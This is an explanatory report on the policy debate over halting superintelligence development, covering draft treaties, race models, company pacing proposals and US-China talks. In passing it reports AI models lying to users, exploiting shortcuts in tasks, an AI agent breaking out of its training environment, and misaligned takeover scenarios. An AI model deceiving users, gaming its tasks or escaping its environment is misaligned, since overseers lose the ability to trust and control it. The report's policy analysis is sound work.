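# Halting the race to superintelligence: who would have to agree, and why the matter is called urgent

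## What is being proposed, and what do "international" and "urgent" mean here?

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have asked governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, but several leading companies say they aim to build one. Most of those who want to stop them also say that only an international agreement could do it and that the matter is urgent. Supporters of different policies all use the words "international" and "urgent", so it helps to know what each group would forbid, which states would have to join, and why they think there is a hurry.

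### The basic terms

The definition of superintelligence above comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The campaigner Andrea Miotti, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), used a lower threshold, AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains". The difference between "most" and "all" matters because AI's abilities are so uneven. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts that one of its internal models had produced. Yet Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that current systems have not reached the level that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes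 as "smarter than humans across the board".

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies train these models by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does well on its training material. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) by 2025, the first being GPT-4. Training on that scale needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle find and count. Both draft treaties therefore contain compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. However, compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to reach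 the same capability with less compute (algorithmic progress), so a fixed threshold permits increasingly capable models over time.

The case for stopping rests largely on the claim that developers cannot rule out misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A model's behaviour emerges as training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, whereas engineers write ordinary software line by line. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can tell from those weights with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers can test a model, but the tests do not show how it would act in situations unlike its training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that researchers understand perhaps three percent of a model's workings, as Miotti (2026) reports in *We Need an International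 Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Present models also lie to users and exploit unintended shortcuts in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. This evidence supports the conclusion that nobody can now guarantee which goals a superintelligence would pursue. It does not show that such a system would destroy humanity, and Scher and colleagues do not try to prove that. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction, roughly what many experts estimate, would be reason enough to stop.

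### The American renaming of AI

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, official meaning in the United States. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". A week earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

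The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the term "artificial intelligence" already covered, so it singles out no new or stronger technology. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives the statutory meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. That is broad enough that a film recommendation service would fit. Federal agencies are to use the new term in their letters, websites and reports, while existing statutes and regulations keep the old one. The president's science adviser also has to propose a new statutory definition, so the official meaning may change.

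The US government has pressed its partners to adopt the term too. Bello notes that in October the steering committee of the International Monetary Fund avoided both names and wrote of "advanced intelligence technologies". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some federal agencies still wrote "AI".

Bello objects that if "superintelligence" refers to every AI system, it can no longer mark the level at which closer checks should begin. The government's usage could also lead people to misread proposals, since a ban on superintelligence in that sense would outlaw spam filters. When Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", he was talking about leadership over China in AI generally. One day later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, by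 which they meant systems that exceed human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity.

### From a single sentence to a draft treaty

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it. The statement contained no specific policy proposal.

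Miotti's draft treaty, from later that year, was an early attempt to write a remedy as legal articles. States would forbid anyone under their control, civilian or military, to develop, possess or use an AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright. Miotti expected algorithmic progress to make the figures obsolete, so member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. An international agency could lift the 10^24 cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely. GPT-4, which the public was already using, had taken more than ten times as much compute as the cap allowed, so the draft as written would have made possessing it illegal.

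The demands became blunter in autumn 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction, whereas the 2023 sentence referred only to a risk. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public is strongly in favour.

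The signatories were an unusual mixture. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the prince and Hinton, an AI pioneer, alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates. The statement has since reached 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reported a poll that found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo, but these results call for some caution because the poll was the organisers' own.

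The signatories may have had different reasons for signing. The preamble mentions economic obsolescence, lost liberties and national security as well as extinction. Someone who signed out of fear for people's livelihoods would be unlikely to be satisfied by proof that engineers can control the system, and would probably care more about the condition of public support than about scientific consensus. The text does not specify who would judge whether either condition is met. It also does not mention an international agreement or a deadline, so the long list of names is evidence of support for a prohibition, but only indirect evidence of support for an urgent treaty.

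Scher and colleagues published their draft a month later to show how such a prohibition could work in practice. It combines limits on training with the tracking of AI chips and a ban on research towards superintelligence, under a council led by the United States and China. People could keep using existing AI, which Miotti's cap would have partly prevented. The halt might last for decades. The drafters concede that it would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

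### What would stop, and until when

A halt is a binding stop to work that advances towards superintelligence, lasting until stated conditions hold. The MIRI draft proposes such a halt, which would take effect well short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI at human level across all cognitive domains) that could automate AI research. They fear recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next.

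The Future of Life Institute asks for something that looks similar, a conditional prohibition on superintelligence itself. Read literally, it would let companies train stronger models for years, provided none of them was a superintelligence. But nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a company might learn only afterwards that it had built one. A government that took the prohibition seriously would probably have to restrict training before that point, which would be close to a halt.

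Sanders and Casar try to draw such a line in their bill, which would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Present models already lie to users at times, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how regulators interpret "deceive". Other proposals target one route to superintelligence. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which three civil-society groups issued during the UN General Assembly, urges states to limit recursive self-improvement.

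Pacing means slowing or staging AI progress without stopping it. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular video creators, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Someone who opposes any ban could still sign it. World leaders at the UN in September 2026 also spoke of pacing. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their remarks on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency of the situation called for practical solutions.

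Ordinary regulation lets companies build if they meet certain conditions. The European Union's AI Act bases most of its rules on what a system is for, such as sorting job applications. It also has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a model that crosses it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", whereas crossing the threshold in Miotti's treaty would be a breach.

The Sanders-Casar bill combines all of these. Besides the ban, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, then require companies to submit plans before development and win approval before release. It would also direct the department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Roll Call reported that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but declined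 to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

### Three claims inside the word "urgent"

The most familiar claim is that the danger is near. Leading companies hope to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and some forecasters expect it within a few years. This claim rests on forecasts and measurements of AI progress, and it weakens if progress stalls.

Campaigners also argue that the chance to prevent superintelligence is closing. An agreement needs verification, a way for parties to check that others keep the rules. Verification looks feasible at present because frontier AI depends on scarce chips and on data centres visible from space. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware to make it harder, possibly within a few years, until the resources needed are too small to monitor and even terrorist groups could assemble them. Scher and colleagues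 add that delay makes chips more likely to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks more likely to loosen. Because this argument concerns chips, factories and software, someone could accept it and still believe that superintelligence is decades off.

Another claim is that the harm could not be undone. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the other large dangers of AI, such as economic upheaval, war or engineered disease, but nobody would be left in a position to correct the mistake if a misaligned superintelligence took control. Irreversibility does not show when the harm would happen, but it rules out the usual approach to safety regulation, which is to wait for an accident and learn from it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

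The claims support different policies if only some of them are true. If the harm is irreversible but distant, and monitoring will stay practicable, governments have time for years of research and negotiation. If superintelligence is distant but monitoring is getting harder, they should at least start counting chips now, even if they leave any ban for later. If the danger is near but the politics are improving, because more governments come to support a treaty after each incident, a short delay might lead to a stronger treaty, at the risk of having no treaty when it matters. The full case for an immediate halt needs some support from all three claims.

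### Two powers, a club of states, or everyone

"International" can mean a deal between the two leading powers, the United States and China. Sanders has urged Trump to agree on limits with President Xi Jinping, and MIRI frames its draft as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later. Two governments can negotiate faster than two hundred, and these two host most frontier development.

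"International" can also mean a club, a group of willing states that bind themselves and pressure outsiders. In Miotti's 2026 version, members would prevent superintelligence at home and respond to attempts elsewhere with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Clubs can be much looser. Signatories from 29 countries, along with the European Commission, have backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states falls far short of prohibiting superintelligence, and neither Finland nor Norway leads the AI race.

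In its widest sense, "international" means near-universal membership, as in the treaties against chemical weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. Miotti modeled his 2023 draft treaty on both and opened it to all states.

In the MIRI plan these are stages. The two powers agree, a coalition forms around them, and eventually nearly every state joins. Scher and colleagues insist that a halt "must extend to all countries", but they would not wait for every country to consent. They believe a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in the other potential developers, or else suppress their work enough that it posed no threat. The rules would then bind states that had never agreed to them, which a treaty relying on consent alone could not do.

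## Why would it not be enough for one country, or the companies themselves, to stop?

Binding states to a treaty they never agreed to is a drastic step, so its advocates have to show that something smaller would fail. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, whichever country it came from. If so, everyone's safety depends on the least cautious developer able to build one. When a careful developer stops, the danger remains because someone less careful takes the lead. Scher and colleagues conclude that if only the cautious stop, others "will continue the march toward superintelligence".

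This argument can fail in at least two ways. If a superintelligence reliably obeyed its makers, it would matter a great deal who built it first, and stopping would look less attractive than winning. And if one developer were far ahead, its restraint alone would protect the world until others caught up, so a lot depends on how long such a lead would last.

### How much time a lead buys

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are for reaching the current frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

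In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from the same year, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a longer estimate of one to two years for the American lead over China, because the United States had about ten times as much computing power. But the gap between the two countries' models can be smaller than the gap in their computing power. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour, two campaigners at ControlAI, write that China has used public access to American systems to make versions that are "nearly as strong".

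As of late 2026, MIRI's shorter figure looks closer to the truth. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and they trail the leading American systems by some months. But a follower that learns partly by copying will slow down once the leader stops producing anything to copy. A Chinese company might catch up in about six months, but its progress beyond the American frontier would probably be slower.

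The estimate for a joint US-China pause is harder to check, because it depends on whoever comes third. Expertise has already spread to other countries. Leahy and Alfour mention that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has formed a superintelligence company in Israel, and that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is starting an AI company in France. A European or Israeli laboratory could also take the weights of a Chinese open model and continue the training, and no pause could recall the copies already downloaded. It would still need a great many chips, which may be what keeps it a couple of years behind. But the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. A gap of a couple of years seems plausible, but the two governments would be unwise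 to count on it.

Progress has also sped up since MIRI made its estimates, which could raise or lower them. If the leaders are advancing faster because they use their own unreleased models for research, followers without such models will fall further behind. But if the cause is better methods that soon leak or are published, followers will speed up too and close the same capability gap in less time.

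### A model of why developers cut corners

A developer who understands the danger can still end up taking risks with it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple game-theory model to show how. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

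Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. But it already had a *1/n* chance of winning, and in that case the reduction only makes its AI more dangerous, an expected loss of *ε/n*. The gain and loss balance when *s = μ/(en)*. If *μ/(en)* is more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

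When *μ* = 2, differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | Nobody's capability | 60% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | Only its own capability | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% |

More teams make matters worse because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless. Less enmity between teams helps because losing to a rival hurts less. More information can add to the danger, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble that it would lack if it didn't know. When every team's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them,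 so the leader is less cautious when its lead is smaller.

There are exceptions. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When capability matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

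The model partly supports the claim that one country's restraint is useless. If one of the five bitter rivals in the table left the race, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 50%, but the remaining four teams would still be skimping on safety. A team that paused and later rejoined would have a smaller lead, and so less room for caution.

It is unclear how much weight the numbers deserve, because they come from a model in which the teams are identical apart from luck, choose only once, and cannot negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. Scher and colleagues disagree, because they think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence at any speed. On their view, even a developer with no rivals would be in danger, so slowing the race would help only if someone used the time to solve alignment.

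### Well-meaning developers and the unilateralist's curse

Rivalry drives the race model, but harm can occur without it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. They consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member could take a step that would affect the rest, such as releasing a genetically altered mosquito or publishing a dangerous discovery. Each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm, and each may be wrong. If the step is harmful, one overly optimistic member is enough for it to happen.

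Suppose five developers could each build a superintelligence, and each has a 20% chance of going ahead when it should not. The chance that all five hold back is *0.8^5*, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead, even though each developer would probably hold back. With ten developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 89%. In general, if each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does so is *1 − (1 − p)^N*.

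The calculation assumes that the five developers decide independently, but real developers probably don't, since they read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. If they always reached the same decision, the chance that any of them continued would be only 20%, though in that case all five would continue. Rivalry can raise the chance above 67% by making each developer more tempted to continue when the others stop. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five always continues. If each is equally likely to be that one, each still has a 20% chance of continuing, but it is certain that one of them will. The chance that at least one developer continues could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on whether developers mostly copy each other's caution or exploit it.

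The calculation also leaves out the fact that developers face the decision again with every new model. If the same five made a second, independent decision with the same odds, the chance of at least one going ahead over the two rounds would be 89%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the evidence looks favourable at all, but a member of a group of four should do so only when it looks favourable by at least one standard deviation. This works without communication, but only if everyone recognises the situation and shares the aim of doing good. A company or government that expects to profit from being first may not share that aim.

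The same arithmetic works against treaties. When every member of a group must consent to something good, a single pessimist can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of vetoes in the UN Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. If a halt took effect only after all five states in a group ratified it, and each had a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, it would fail about two times in three. This is a good reason to let an agreement start before everyone has joined.

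The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Its defence may well be right about ordinary innovation, where society can keep the successes and abandon the failures. It is weaker for a step that could kill everyone, because later successes could not make up for it.

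### What a country could usefully do by itself

Leahy and Alfour think it would be good for any country to ban superintelligence on its own, without waiting for others. An uncontrollable system that could stage a coup would threaten the government that hosted it as much as anyone else, so a country that forbids one gives up nothing worth having. They see what they call precursors, such as data centres, chips and today's AI systems, differently because these bring military, scientific and economic power. They call an American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". They also think it would fail to achieve its aim, since companies could improve their algorithms, use the data centres they already have, or build new ones in the United Arab Emirates or China.

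Whether a country could adopt the national ban Leahy and Alfour favour without giving anything up depends on when the ban applied. If it covered only finished superintelligence, the country would lose nothing, but the ban might come too late, as might the Future of Life Institute's prohibition read literally. An earlier limit on training would restrict the precursors that Leahy and Alfour want to keep, so a country would probably have to give up more to get more protection.

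In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute named four measures that it wanted every country to adopt immediately. Its president, Aguirre, called first for licences that require companies to guarantee, both before development and before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. The second measure would make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable in serious cases. The third would halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, and the fourth would close countries' markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

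A country could impose liability without waiting for any other state to act. The exclusion rule would also reach foreign companies, which would have to comply if they wanted to sell there, though its force would depend on the size of the market. It would do little about a military project or a company that sold nothing abroad. If nobody can yet guarantee how a frontier model will behave in new situations, a regulator who took the wording of the licensing rule seriously would have to refuse most licences, which would be close to a national halt.

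Many American politicians and executives object that even modest rules would let China win. Alexander estimated the cost of bills that require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. He estimates that two nonprofits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $20 million a year between them, and he allowed $25 million for a company doing the work itself. That is about a thousandth of the cost of a training run, which might be $25 billion or more. People in the laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He added another 1% for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With that 2% loss, an American model that would have been ten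 times the size of its best Chinese rival would be about 9.8 times the size.

By comparison, selling advanced American chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times, according to Institute for Progress figures that Alexander cites. This is a strong answer to anyone who opposes safety testing on national security grounds but is happy to export the chips. It is less helpful on the question of a halt, because Alexander was estimating the burden of tests and paperwork. A country that stopped training altogether would lose its lead, and he notes that most people who want to stop AI progress are asking for a mutual pause.

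Leahy and Alfour doubt that a national halt could start an international one. They argue that a country that stopped first would be taking a "leap of faith" that its adversaries would follow, and they see no reason why China would. They prefer agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of states has joined, so that no country has to go first. Alexander is more hopeful about small steps, because China has its own debate about whether it is in a position to put safety first, and visible caution in America might strengthen the Chinese officials who favour doing so. Some national rules would also lead to the development of equipment that a treaty needs, such as chips whose location governments can check.

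Biological weapons offer a partial precedent. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. But the United States still had nuclear weapons, so it gave up fairly little, and the Soviet Union joined the convention while secretly expanding its own programme. A country that gave up the lead in AI would lose much more. It seems more likely to start an international halt by promising to stop when others do, and by preparing the laws and inspections in advance, than by stopping first and hoping others follow. If it did stop first, its offer to stay stopped would matter to China for perhaps six months.

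### From the pause letter to shared limits

A handful of companies develop frontier AI, and in principle they could slow down without government involvement. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year. According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. As long as every company believes the others would continue without it, none has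 much reason to stop first.

In autumn 2026 the heads of the companies themselves began asking for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that safety work could no longer keep up with the models and that companies had to improve them more slowly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Some restraint followed. OpenAI says that in September it suspended training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. Anthropic delayed the first stage of its next model's training from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the company will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

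A company that delays alone loses some of its lead over its rivals. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks gives up almost a quarter of its lead if its nearest Chinese rival is six months behind. Campaigners for a halt have much longer delays in mind.

On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that all frontier laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their proposal would pace development, and could halt it if the safeguards never arrived. Altman and Brockman want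 shared rules because cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind, and the campaigners make the same argument against acting alone. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

### The trouble with perplexity

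Altman and Brockman suggested using a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and better models score lower. Researchers often use an equivalent number called loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores and proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

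Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in return, but found three faults with basing a limit on loss.

Loss measures only what a model learns in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it reads enormous amounts of text. Much of a model's usefulness comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for doing them well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it is the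 weaker model.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they might have much more trouble recognizing cheating in an unusual choice of training data that also had a legitimate purpose.

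Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit might therefore slow AI down while making it more dangerous. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

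*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) provides some evidence on how much a perplexity limit would achieve. It covers open-weight models that reason step by step before they answer. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (margin of error 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behaved similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. This could easily be too optimistic, because companies under a cap would put their best people to work on everything it didn't cover.

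Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway. They expect it to delay progress somewhat, and they think a flawed standard that laboratories actually followed could be amended later. They worry more about an overhang, a stock of better training methods that companies discover during the slowdown but do not use. A company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and return to nearly the original trend. Spies or departing employees could also carry the methods to a developer that had never signed. To prevent an overhang, the companies would have to limit research on algorithms as well as the training of large models, and outsiders would find the limits on research harder to check.

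Publishing the scores carries a small risk because, as Pachocki admits, it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge usually makes a continuing race more dangerous, though they also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. The disclosures are therefore worth the risk mainly if a shared limit follows.

### Competition law, and the companies outside the room

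Karpf objects to companies setting the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives lead to a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could benefit the leading company. Karpf grants that Amodei may be genuinely worried, but rivals still have grounds to distrust limits that the leader helped design, and the public has grounds to want someone else to enforce them.

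Competition law is also an obstacle. It generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers usually lose by it, and a pact to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. AI companies have asked for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and suggests how the companies could hold safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. A company could avoid much of the legal problem by adopting a limit separately, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could follow individually, but any of them could then abandon it. If a government set the limit by law, companies could follow it without making an agreement among themselves, and none could leave when it became inconvenient. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accordingly combines voluntary steps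 with principles for legislation.

An American law would not reach developers such as Alibaba, a Chinese internet company that Leahy and Alfour say openly pursues superintelligence. A pact among the American laboratories, even if all of them kept it, would gain roughly the same six months as a national pause, and less if their unused methods leaked. Adding the leading Chinese companies would bring the delay closer to MIRI's couple of years. But those companies seem unlikely to join without their government's approval, and American companies seem unlikely to trust their promises without inspections that only governments could authorise. Altman seems to accept that companies cannot settle this among themselves. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

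## Why do the United States and China come first, and how far have they got?

If companies cannot settle the matter among themselves, governments have to, and nearly every proposal for an international agreement starts with the United States and China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, MIRI's draft treaty would put the two countries in charge, and people who want only modest safety talks usually mean talks between these two governments. Those talks began in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They have agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither has accepted any limit on development.

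### Why an agreement needs both

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and so is most of the computing power. *Trends in AI supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) reports that, across about 500 machines, the United States had about 75% of the combined performance, China 15%, and everyone else about 10%. The data cover only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so the shares are rough.

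An agreement without the United States would leave the leading laboratories free to carry on. If China stayed out instead, MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement signed by every state except these two would resemble the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which more than 70 states have joined, none of them with nuclear weapons.

The two powers also have the best means of getting other states to join. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by both to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail. The United States controls exports of the most advanced chips. China has a following of its own. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence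 Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. A government that distrusts one power may listen to the other, so a joint request would be hard to refuse.

An agreement would need some things that neither country controls. Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would get around the legal difficulty of Taiwan's status, but not the political one. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.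 A dispute over Taiwan could interrupt talks on AI just as easily.

### A council of two

MIRI's draft agreement puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council sets policy, approves the budget and appoints a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, check what they are used for and monitor research. All the council's active decisions need consensus, and each member can veto any of the technical body's decisions. The council may admit new members or invite other states to its discussions, but the two founders could keep every other country out. Other countries have obvious reasons to dislike that arrangement.

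Suppose a company wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. The draft bans new training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval above 10^22, so this run would need permission. The company's government would give the technical body the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and training could start only after both had agreed in writing. Inspectors from either country could therefore block a company's training run in the other.

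Under the consensus rule, neither power could loosen or tighten the limits alone. This would protect the halt if one government lost interest in it, but it would also make the limits hard to tighten. In an emergency the Director-General could lower a compute threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The draft's ban on research is meant to stop that trend. If the ban failed, a government that wanted the treaty to fail could stay in it and block any tightening. After three years, a training run just under the cap could achieve what had once taken 27 times as much compute.

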